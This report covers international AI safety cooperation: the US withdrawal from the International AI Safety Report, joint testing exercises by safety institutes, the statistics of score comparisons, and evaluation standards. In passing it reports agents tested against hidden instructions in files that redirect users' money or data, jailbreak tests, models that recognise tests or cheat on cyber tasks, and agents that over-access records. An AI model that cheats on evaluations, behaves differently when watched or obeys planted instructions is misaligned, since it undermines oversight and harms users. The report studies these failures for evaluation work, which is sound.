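The United States supported the report at Bletchley Park and nominated Khan to the panel for both the interim and the first full versions. In July 2025, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still included a US nominee, Abby Warren, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 report does not list the United States among the countries that nominated panel members. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

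The US government does not appear to have given a public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked for one. Officials may have objected to the findings or simply wanted less to do with international projects. But less than three weeks later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it was still willing to join some international texts on AI. That declaration never mentions risk, the report's main subject, which suggests, but does not prove, that the report's content affected the US decision.

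The immediate loss was more political than scientific. Researchers at American universities still helped to write the report, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The UK, the EU, Canada, Australia and China all had nominees on the panel. But the US government, which has the most direct legal authority over the leading developers, has not accepted the report as a common starting point. This makes the report less useful to allies who want to persuade Washington.

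### Has the report changed a decision?

Governments have welcomed the report, but there appears to be no documented case of one acting differently because of it. Convincing evidence would be a law, budget or testing plan that relied on a particular finding, along with some sign that the government would otherwise have chosen differently.

The Australian government published a page about the second edition, *International AI safety report 2026*. The page names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu, and the Australian organisations that contributed. It shows that officials thought the report worth promoting, but not that they changed any policy.

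Judging by the summit declarations, the report had little influence on what governments were willing to sign. Governments received the two full reports shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, then endorsed texts that described no severe risks. Bengio had modest hopes for New Delhi. He told the news site Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that he did not expect treaties but that international coordination "can be informal". He may be right, though informal influence is hard to detect from outside.

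Smaller decisions would be easier to trace to the report. Bengio and colleagues identified gaps in the evidence throughout the 2026 edition, and a government could cite one of them when it funds new research. An institute could also cite the report's warning about models that behave differently under evaluation when it redesigns its tests to catch them.

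## Testing the same model in several countries

An institute that redesigns a test needs to know whether its partners would get the same result from it, because governments can rely on one another's findings only if scores from different countries are roughly comparable. Even when three institutes gave one model the same school maths questions in 2024, their first scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%.

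Governments use "joint testing" for three different activities:

- Several institutes separately run the same test on the same model and compare their scores. They learn how much the result depends on the tester.
- Institutes divide one test between them. For example, one runs the model while others translate the questions and mark the answers. Together they can cover more than any of them could alone, but a mistake may go unnoticed because nobody repeats the work.
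- Two institutes examine an unreleased model together. They want to learn about that particular model, and its developer may still have time to fix what they find.

The Network's exercises have mostly mixed repeated tests with divided work. The American and British institutes have also tested unreleased models as a pair.

### The Network's exercises

| Exercise | Lead institutes | Models | Tasks | Languages |
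|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, multilingual questions | 14, in one of the three tests |
| Multilingual exercise, first results February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests and attempts to get past safeguards | 10 |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore and the UK, with Japan | Two unnamed models on data leaks and fraud, two on cybersecurity | Multi-step tasks using software tools | 9, for data leaks and fraud |

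The three institutes that led the pilot wanted to learn about testing rather than about the model. They chose Llama 3.1 405B because Meta publishes its weights, so they did not have to negotiate access. They tested it on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a way of scoring the answers. The members knew models already scored near the top on at least two of these benchmarks.

On GSM8K, the maths benchmark, Singapore's score was 6.5 points below the American one. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and read through the model's answers together to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of its reasoning, and their software picked out the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose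 from 89.9% to 96.2%. A government that saw only Singapore's first score would have thought the model made almost three times as many mistakes as the Americans found.

The gap on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from how each team prompted the model. The British team gave it basic instructions and scored it at 73.3. Singapore added four worked examples and got 77.5. The Americans wrote detailed instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and got 82.7. None of these scores was an error. They measure the model's performance with different amounts of help, and the Americans did the most to get its best performance.

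The members mostly divided the work of the multilingual exercise. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and staff from the other institutes helped translate more than 6,000 prompts and mark the answers. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) came out on 10 February, the opening day of the Paris summit, and a full report followed in June.

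*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a later edition of that report, found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English. Human markers accepted an average of 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of these prompts. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, so a country cannot estimate its own results by slightly lowering the English ones.

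The United States had helped lead the pilot, but it is not listed as a participant in either the multilingual exercise or the agent exercise. The agent testers used American code for one of their cybersecurity benchmarks, however. The other nine members took part in both exercises.

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. In the agent exercise, Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful. Others were harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest, such as posting a set of messages that included a password, were easy to handle carelessly.

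*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one. These figures measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. Agents tested in English failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian institute tested the models in Farsi and found that they often began a harmful task but completed only part of it, because they could not operate the tools. A regulator who looked only at completed attacks would have missed these attempts. The institute's staff expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

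The cybersecurity part of the agent exercise was closest to a controlled experiment. The British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two other models on 119 practice problems, in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text in a computer system. They agreed on standard settings, then changed one at a time to measure its effect on the score. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

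The Network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise for all its members. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an account of the members' July meeting in Seoul, describes new guidance and plans for more work on agents but no new joint test.

Two members, Singapore and South Korea, have continued testing on their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tested three agents on 12 everyday office and personal tasks. Both institutes used the same scenarios but built their own test systems and deliberately kept the differences between them. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. Agents often did the job they were given but opened records they did not need or sent information to the wrong people.

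Baek and colleagues also dealt with the problem Canada had found in Farsi. An agent that never sends an email cannot leak anything in it, so they left such cases out of the safety score, rather than counting them as safe, and recorded how often they occurred.

### What the United States and the United Kingdom have tested together

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together. They published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. UK AISI calls both pre-deployment evaluations. As of late October 2026, its blog listed no later joint test of an unreleased model. The two institutes may have run other joint tests without publishing them, since developers have reasons to keep unreleased products secret.

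In 2025 both institutes helped OpenAI improve its safeguards, but they worked on different problems. US CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July, according to OpenAI. From May to August, UK AISI tested whether safeguards would prevent people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 for biological attacks, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The public accounts do not suggest that either institute repeated the other's tests.

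The two institutes published another joint result in July 2026, this time on a Chinese model. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The institutes tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before that deadline. This was not a pre-deployment test in the usual sense, because Kimi K3 was already available to users, but it came before the planned release of the weights, which would be irreversible.

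The testers found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading American models. In one set of 41 tasks, the American models fully succeeded on 20 and Kimi K3 on none, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to the technology site TechInformed. The testers had made the network vulnerable on purpose and given the model a way in, and nobody was defending the network.

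One success in ten attempts proves that the model can complete the attack under those conditions, but ten attempts are too few to estimate precisely how often it would succeed. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. The results on the 41 tasks are better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind its American rivals.

The two governments may find it easier to publish a joint result on a Chinese model than on an American one, because no American company has to give permission or worry about how the result will affect its sales. But for allies that rely mostly on American models, joint tests of those models would be more useful.

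### Why the same test gives different scores

To run a test, an institute writes a prompt, lets the model answer within certain limits and scores the answer. Two institutes can make different choices at each stage, even with the same questions and model.

**The prompt** tells the model what to do. In the pilot's reading test, the highest score came from a prompt with detailed instructions. But in the agent exercise, adding instructions to reason in steps lowered one model's score on the easier cybersecurity benchmark from 56.5% to 50.8%. The effect was not significant when Seah and colleagues analysed all the results together. Probably no single prompt is best for every model, so an institute that uses the same wording for all of them may underestimate some.

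**Sampling settings** control how random a model's answers are. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how likely each possible next token is, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes it pick unlikely tokens more often. When testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier benchmark fell by 39%. The other model was much less sensitive to the change, perhaps because the testers had also limited it to the most likely tokens.

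Chance affects the results even when the settings stay the same. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every cybersecurity problem. On the easier benchmark, which had 79 problems, one model had both successes and failures on 39 problems, and the second model did on 45. An institute that counts a problem as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeds will therefore report a much higher score than one that averages all the attempts.

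**Token limits** cap how much text a model can produce, so a low limit can cut it off before it reaches an answer. In the agent exercise, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference, because the models had stopped making progress long before. That result may not apply to newer models. UK AISI reported in 2026 that agents' measured abilities changed when the institute let them use more computing power.

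**Tools** determine what an agent can do. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, both agents found workarounds, but on one benchmark, one used 13 times as many additional tokens as before and the other 120 times as many. With a tight token limit, losing a tool could therefore lower the score a lot.

The test system can also be faulty. Seah and colleagues found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. A better agent might have found the right file, but a score that includes such failures underestimates what the model can do.

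Translation can change a task without anyone noticing. If a translator changes a name in the instructions but not in the tool, the agent may look for a record that does not exist. The right answer can also depend on where the user lives, because laws differ between countries. The Canadian institute translated prompts into Cantonese for Hong Kong but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer worked as a test of copyright infringement, because Eliot's copyright in Canada had expired in 2016.

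**The grader** decides whether an answer passes. Institutes often use another AI model for this, since human grading is slow and expensive. In the multilingual exercise, the grading model disagreed with human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the language and the grading model. These rates are larger than many of the differences between languages that the testers were trying to measure.

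Human markers sometimes disagree too, for instance about whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of cyber capability, so institutes also need a common rule for answers that a model gets by cheating.

Institutes could remove most of these differences by using identical set-ups, but the same set-up may suit one model better than another. The Network, which now uses the acronym NAAIMES, advises in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that scoring should always be comparable, while prompts and settings should depend on the purpose of the test.

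### How to tell a real difference from chance

Suppose two institutes each run the same model once on the same 100 tasks. The model scores 42 at Institute A and 54 at Institute B. The 12-point gap could come from a difference between their set-ups or from chance.

Statisticians judge this with the standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance. As a rule of thumb, chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of more than two standard errors. If we know only the two totals, we have to treat them as independent samples, as if each institute had chosen its own 100 tasks. With $n$ tasks and success rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the standard error of the gap is:

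$$SE_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}$$

$$= \sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.58}{100} + \frac{0.54 \times 0.46}{100}} \approx 0.070$$

That is about 7 points, so the gap is only 1.7 standard errors. Chance could explain it, since two equally good set-ups would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time.

Now suppose the institutes compare their results task by task:

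| | B: pass | B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pass | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| A: fail | 14 | 44 | 58 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

They disagree on only 16 tasks. The model passed 14 of these only at B ($b = 14$) and two only at A ($c = 2$). The standard error for paired results is:

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

$$= \frac{1}{100}\sqrt{16 - \frac{12^2}{100}} \approx 0.038$$

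The standard error is now about 3.8 points, and the same gap is more than three times that. If neither set-up were better, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would be about 0.4%.

The paired standard error is smaller because most tasks are hard for both institutes or easy for both. The formula for independent samples treats differences in task difficulty as chance variation, even though both institutes used the same tasks. But pairing does not always strengthen the evidence for a gap. If the institutes had disagreed on 60 tasks, split 36 to 24, the gap would still be 12 points, but the paired standard error would be about 7.7, so chance could explain the gap.

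Institutes therefore need to share their results for each task, not just their totals. If two institutes already have the same tasks, they can exchange a list of task numbers marked "pass" or "fail" without sending any sensitive questions or answers. The list could still reveal something about a model's dangerous abilities, but much less than a full record of the test would.

In the pilot, after the teams had fixed their code, the American score on the maths test was 96.4%, plus or minus 0.5, and the British score was 94.8%, plus or minus 0.6. These margins match one standard error for a test of about 1,300 questions, which is the length of GSM8K. If they are standard errors, the gap of 1.6 points is twice its own standard error of about 0.8, so a small difference between the two set-ups may have remained after the fixes. On the reading test, the scores were 9.4 points apart with a standard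 error of only 0.5, so chance does not explain that gap.

In the leak and fraud tests, by contrast, the institutes had only 156 tasks per language and ran each model once, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Seah and colleagues noted that a 2-point difference between languages was only about three tasks, and they put more weight on how the agents behaved than on exact scores.

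A statistical test can show that two set-ups probably differ, but not which one is better. It can also mislead testers who make many comparisons. If they try 20 changes that have no effect, about one will probably appear to matter by the usual two-standard-error rule.

### Matching scores and safe models

At the end of the pilot, Singapore's and the United States' results on the maths test differed by 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the two countries could measure the same thing in the same way. If Australia later receives a result from an institute that has passed such a check, its officials have a reason to trust the method and can spend their limited budget on something else.

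Institutes that use the same faulty task, the same software and the same grading model will probably make the same mistakes, so they can agree and all be wrong. Singapore and South Korea reduced this risk by building separate test systems. This makes differences between their scores harder to explain, but a finding that appears in both systems is less likely to come from a fault in one of them.

Matching scores also cannot show that a model is safe. The pilot tested school maths and reading, which reveal almost nothing about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Even a test on a dangerous subject covers only the tasks in it. Models also recognised tests in the agent exercise, where some agents remarked that they were in a simulation while carrying out harmful tasks.

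The exercises were not meant to certify models, and the institutes said the results were not their main interest. In the reports on the multilingual and agent exercises, the institutes did not say which model got which score. This may make it easier for members to cooperate without embarrassing a company, but it also means a government could not use those scores to decide whether to restrict a particular model.

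## Turning shared tests into common standards

A government can rely on a partner's test scores more easily if the two agreed beforehand how testers should produce and report them. The Network's members have begun to write down such agreements, but so far these are only advice, well short of a technical standard that a regulator could use in its decisions.

### What makes a document a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issue many of the world's technical standards. They define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus requires that nobody with an important stake still firmly opposes a substantial point, but it does not require unanimity.

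A benchmark is only a measuring tool, such as the school maths questions in the Network's pilot. Best practice is what experienced testers recommend, such as running each question several times. Guidance is advice that an authority publishes, and it often contains best practice. An institute can publish guidance at any time, but it needs a recognised body to turn that guidance into a standard. Politicians use the word "standard" more loosely. When Burnham told UK AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, he probably did not mean ISO standards, which can take three years to write.

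Companies can ignore even a formal standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. The EU gives some standards more force by "harmonising" them. The European Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, and publishes a reference to it if satisfied with it. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

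| Stage | Who controls it | Example | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute's own method | The institute | UK AISI's method for capability elicitation | None |
| National guidance | A government agency | NIST's drafts on evaluation | None by itself |
| Shared best practice | The Network's members | Guidance of July 2026 | None |
| International standard | National standards bodies, voting in ISO and IEC | ISO/IEC 42001, on how organisations manage AI | None, unless a law or contract refers to it |
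| Harmonised European standard | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Standards for high-risk AI systems | Presumption that a company complies |

The institutes lose control of a text when it reaches ISO and IEC, because each country votes through its national standards body. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, casts the American vote, and the British Standards Institution casts the British one. The EU has no vote, although its member states' bodies do. Institutes can still send experts to argue for a text. NIST, for example, takes part in American and international standards work on AI agents (NIST, 2026). But China and India vote too, so a method that all ten Network members support could still fail.

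A formal standard can also cover much less than its name suggests. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor can certify a company under it even if no one has tested what its models can do.

### The Network's first guidance

In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first shared guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that others have already designed and that software can mark, mostly tests of what a model can do.

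The members left out tests of safeguards, of agents and of how a model tends to behave. They also left out human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model than with, say, an internet search. The excluded tests bear most directly on weapons and loss of control. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run those first. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, repeats the exclusions for Australian readers, who might otherwise mistake the guidance for a complete method of safety testing.

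Evaluators should first write down why they are testing and which ability they want to measure. The ability should be specific, such as answering graduate-level science questions rather than being "good at science". They should then survey the public benchmarks and read some of the questions themselves. A benchmark cannot separate the leading models if they all score near the top, and a high score means little if the answers were in the training data. The members also warn that evaluators who use automatic marking may be tempted to measure whatever software can mark instead of what they wanted to know.

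Under the guidance, evaluators should mark every model by the same rules, make the test resemble real use, and balance the number of questions against the cost. The Network's members have not agreed on whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice, so two institutes with very different budgets could both follow the guidance and get results of very different precision.

The most specific advice concerns capability elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance out of it. A tester who keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions has partly fitted the prompt to those questions, and the score will be too high. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, they suggest dividing the questions into three separate sets:

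- two to five questions for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning.

Reserving some questions for the final test protects the score from tuning toward a hoped-for result but makes it less precise. If an institute reserves 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions and the model gets about half of them right, the standard error is 7 percentage points, twice what it would be on all 200. When a benchmark does not come already divided, evaluators also divide the questions themselves. Two institutes that each chose 50 questions at random would have only about 12 in common, so they could hardly compare their results question by question. Institutes that want comparable scores would also have to agree on how to divide the questions, which is not part of the guidance.

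Evaluators should try a few questions first to catch errors before running the full test. They should keep full records of the model's answers and the automatic marking, along with the model version, settings and code. They should also record whether the developer's safeguards were on and which provider ran the model, because providers sometimes run the same model in a weaker form.

The Network suggests checking for this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is sensible, but it could bias the results, because looking for mistakes only where they differ from the published scores will tend to bring them closer to those scores. Evaluators could reduce this risk by also looking for errors in some of the results that match.

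Evaluators should also read transcripts, especially of failed or odd attempts, to check whether the model cheated or recognised the test. A model may recognise a test without saying so.

Nearly all of this advice uses the word "should". ISO standards use "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements, so an auditor can check whether the requirements have been met. Because the Network's guidance contains almost no requirements, no one can certify that an evaluator has complied with it.

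### The American draft behind it

The Network's guidance builds on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. US CAISI wrote the draft, drawing on its experience of testing frontier models with American companies. It is also voluntary, and its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

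The Network's guidance closely follows the first two parts of the American draft and often refers readers to it for detail. The members added more advice on elicitation, including UK AISI's three-way division of questions. They wrote no counterpart to the third part and say that interpreting results is out of scope. They evidently found it harder to agree on what a score should mean to a government than on how to run a test, although shared ways of interpreting results were one of the four areas of work in the Network's founding mission.

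US CAISI has been open about its influence. In February, NIST (2026) wrote that the members' preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts" and that US CAISI would keep advocating for American interests in the Network. The partners may have good reason to accept this, because American companies are more likely to cooperate with methods their own government helped write, and keeping the questions used for tuning separate from those used for final testing favours no country. The influence would matter more if the members moved on to deciding which risks to test for or what score should cause concern.

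The United States may also write the next text first. On 24 November 2026, NIST asked in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comments on a draft about uplift, one of the subjects the Network had left out. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a recent executive order requires American agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Many researchers use that term for a system far more capable than any human, so if the members adapt the American draft, they will first have to change its terminology.

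### What the members have not settled

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a paper on one of the questions.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people usually use a model as part of a product that adds company documents, filters, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. A model that invents historical facts may invent a refund policy when it runs a customer service chatbot. If the chatbot can issue refunds, it may also pay the wrong one. Evaluators should therefore give the system the same tools and data it will have in use, while keeping the test isolated from real customers.

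Setting one pass mark for such different products is hard. The Singaporean authors suggest naming some failures that are unacceptable whatever the average score, and otherwise comparing a system with its previous version, with similar systems or with people doing the same job. They accept that results for different systems are difficult to compare, and they call for shared reporting standards. A standard for whole systems would therefore probably set the test procedure and the report format, with the pass mark decided case by case. NIST has moved in a similar direction with a draft framework that helps organisations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

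Canada's institute addressed disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a paper published by the Canadian innovation ministry (ISED). The paper recommends maximum transparency by default. Evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. They should withhold questions with dangerous content, techniques for getting past safeguards, and enough of the test set to stop developers from training on it. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and the developer could see the weaknesses it needs to fix.

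The Canadian paper also recommends reporting a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The paper warns that a second model with 87 may not be better, though a question-by-question comparison could show that it is. NIST has proposed a more elaborate statistical model for such results and tried it on 22 leading AI models. A common standard would have to be stricter than the Network's guidance, which accepts several ways of stating uncertainty, so two members can follow it and report different margins for the same answers.

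According to UK AISI, the French institute, INESIA, recommends that evaluators who lack time, money or access first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. They can then begin with a light test and test further if they find a signal. This should suit the Network's smaller members, which cannot test everything. But a light test can miss an ability that takes effort to elicit, and the evaluator may stop there. A clean result from a light test should therefore count for little when the risk is severe.

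The EU AI Office has a legal reason to care about the same question, because it must not burden companies more than necessary. Its staff helped write a paper in *Science* on how much testing is enough, which the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes. In February, the members had not agreed on two harder questions: how flexible report templates should be, and whether every evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The Canadian authors think templates are useful but must stay flexible, which leaves open how much two reports may differ.

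### Three routes, and the price of speed

Kristina Fort's *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety* (2024) sets out three routes by which institutes could help make international standards. The bilateral route runs between the United States and China, and America's partners might join. The plurilateral route brings together the governments that signed the Seoul Declaration. The multilateral route is open to all countries. Fort proposed that the institutes work on all three and keep the results consistent.

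The Network is close to the plurilateral route, and its record shows that a small group can work quickly. Its members discussed best practice in San Diego in December 2025 and finished the guidance seven months later, whereas ISO allows its committees up to three years for a standard. But most of the world's governments had no say in the Network's text, so they have less reason to adopt it. International standards also have a legal advantage, because World Trade Organization members must base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. However, this rule concerns goods and may not cover an AI model that people use online.

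A US–China agreement would need the fewest signatures but perhaps the most trust, since each side would suspect the other of using the talks to learn about its models. Two friendly institutes can work faster. UK AISI and US CAISI wrote a joint paper on analysing the records of a test, and the Network now recommends the paper to evaluators everywhere in its guidance. The wider group can adopt a pair's work in this way without negotiation, as long as nobody's interests are at stake.

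The trade-off between speed and legitimacy therefore depends on what the standard covers. Few governments will object to a common format for test records, but a threshold for severe risk could stop a company from selling its product, and countries outside the Network would want a voice in setting it.

### European standards and the pace of the models

Europe has the most experience of writing AI standards against a deadline. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas to support the AI Act, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. They missed their April 2025 deadline. That October they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work and released a first draft, on quality management, for public comment. At that point they hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. The delay was one reason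 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027.

These standards cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not frontier models. For frontier models, companies can use the EU's code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no established common international standards for advanced AI safety either. They hoped that work between institutes and developers would provide a basis for them.

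Critics of formal standards can cite this record to argue that standards will always lag behind the models. A committee that started work in early 2024 would have written a standard for chatbots, and agents would have been in use by the time it finished. The Network worked much faster, but its guidance still did not cover agents in the month when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An outdated standard can also do harm, because a company may use it to defend a test that everyone in the field knows is too easy.

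The best approach is to standardise the parts of testing that change slowly. Whatever the next models can do, testers will still need to keep full records, separate the questions used for tuning from those in the final test, state the uncertainty in their results and identify the exact model tested. A standard can require all this and leave the choice of benchmark to guidance that institutes update every few months. Regulators would then have a stable standard to refer to in law.

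This answers the complaint about speed but loses some of what people hope to get from standards, because a company could keep perfect records of an easy test. Someone still has to judge which tests are hard enough. For now the institutes do that, but their advice is not binding.

### Could a British test count in Brussels?

Under mutual recognition, two governments each accept the other's tests or inspections in place of their own. For example, under their 2020 trade agreement, the EU and the UK can each rely on the other's inspections of medicine factories. Inspectors on both sides follow closely matching rules, which AI testers do not have.

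Suppose UK AISI tests an American model before release and finds that it gives substantial help with a biological weapon. The company plans to sell the model in the EU. The EU AI Office could use the British result in three ways:

1. It could treat the result as a tip and ask the company for information. It needs no agreement on standards for that.
2. It could weigh the result as evidence alongside the company's own tests, if UK AISI and the company agreed to share enough detail.
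3. It could accept the result instead of testing the model itself. Only this would be mutual recognition.

The first two are possible now, but no public agreement allows the third. The Network's founders had a more modest aim. In November 2024 the European Commission wrote of eventually reaching "complementary testing", in which members' tests would add to one another.

The Office would have much to gain. Its AI safety unit has just over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, while UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The Office already uses outside help from the consultancy Technopolis Group, which is developing evaluations to support enforcement of the AI Act (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*). The Office can tell a contractor what to test and how, but it has no such control over an institute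 that answers to the British prime minister.

Before the Office could accept a British result in place of its own, the two would have to agree on at least the following:

- **The model.** They need to know that the version UK AISI tested is the one on sale in Europe, with the same safeguards, and how large an update would make the result expire.
- **The risk.** They need the same definition of the danger and of the score at which it becomes serious. Governments have failed to agree on such thresholds since Seoul.
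- **The method.** The EU's code requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid, both within the test and for real use. UK AISI would have to show that its tests meet these conditions.
- **The testers.** Each side needs a way to check the other's competence, for example by repeating a sample of its tests. An existing standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, could serve as a model.
- **The records.** The Office would need results for each task and some transcripts, including material that the British government or the company may want to keep secret.
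- **Disputes.** A company facing a fine could challenge the result in court, so UK AISI would have to let it see and contest the evidence.

The Office would find it easier to accept a finding of danger than a clean result, because it could ask for the transcript and try to reproduce the finding. To trust a clean result, it might have to repeat much of the testing.

The arrangement would also be lopsided. A British test result could help a company meet its legal duties in the EU, but a European result couldn't do the same in the UK, which has no frontier AI law. Britain would still gain information, and companies would avoid repeating some tests.

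The most serious obstacle is that companies give UK AISI access voluntarily, and they may refuse if its results go to a regulator that can fine them. UK AISI could then lose, because of mutual recognition, the access that makes its results worth recognising. The two sides could limit the risk by letting the company decide whether to submit a British result, but companies would then submit mainly favourable ones.

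France would be an easier partner to start with. *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview published by the French computer science institute Inria, says that INESIA already works within the AI Act's framework and will provide metrics and methods for the systems the Act regulates. The Office and INESIA could try out shared records and repeated tests under one body of law, then offer the UK the same terms.

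## Agreements between governments and access to unreleased models

The EU AI Office and France's INESIA could share test records under the same body of law. Most pairs of institutes do not share a body of law, so their governments set out their joint plans in a memorandum of understanding (MOU). An MOU is usually a statement of intent that neither side can enforce in court. MOUs between institutes typically cover sharing information, exchanging staff and running joint tests.

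An MOU between two institutes cannot guarantee access to an unreleased model, because the model belongs to a company that is not a party to the agreement. US CAISI may be able to tell UK AISI how it tested a model and what it found, but it cannot hand over the model itself.

### What the governments have agreed

The American and British governments signed their agreement on 1 April 2024. They planned to share information about the capabilities and risks of advanced models, run at least one joint test on a publicly available model and look into exchanging staff. Later that year they went further and jointly tested two unreleased models.

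The two governments recommitted to the partnership in September 2025, after the Trump administration had changed the American institute's name and purpose. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, they promised to work on measurement and standards, improve their understanding of the most capable models and exchange "talent between the Institutes". A tester who spends six months at a partner institute can learn habits and shortcuts that are not written down.

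The UK and Canada announced their partnership in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- **Standards.** The two governments will work on interoperable standards, so that each can recognise good security practices in the other country, and choose priorities for future international standards.
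- **Information.** They will share more about security problems, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports, and exchange lessons on making their societies more resilient.
- **Technical work.** They will hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

The Five Eyes channels are the most practical addition because they let the two governments securely share results about weapons and cyberattacks. The EU cannot use them because it is not a member.

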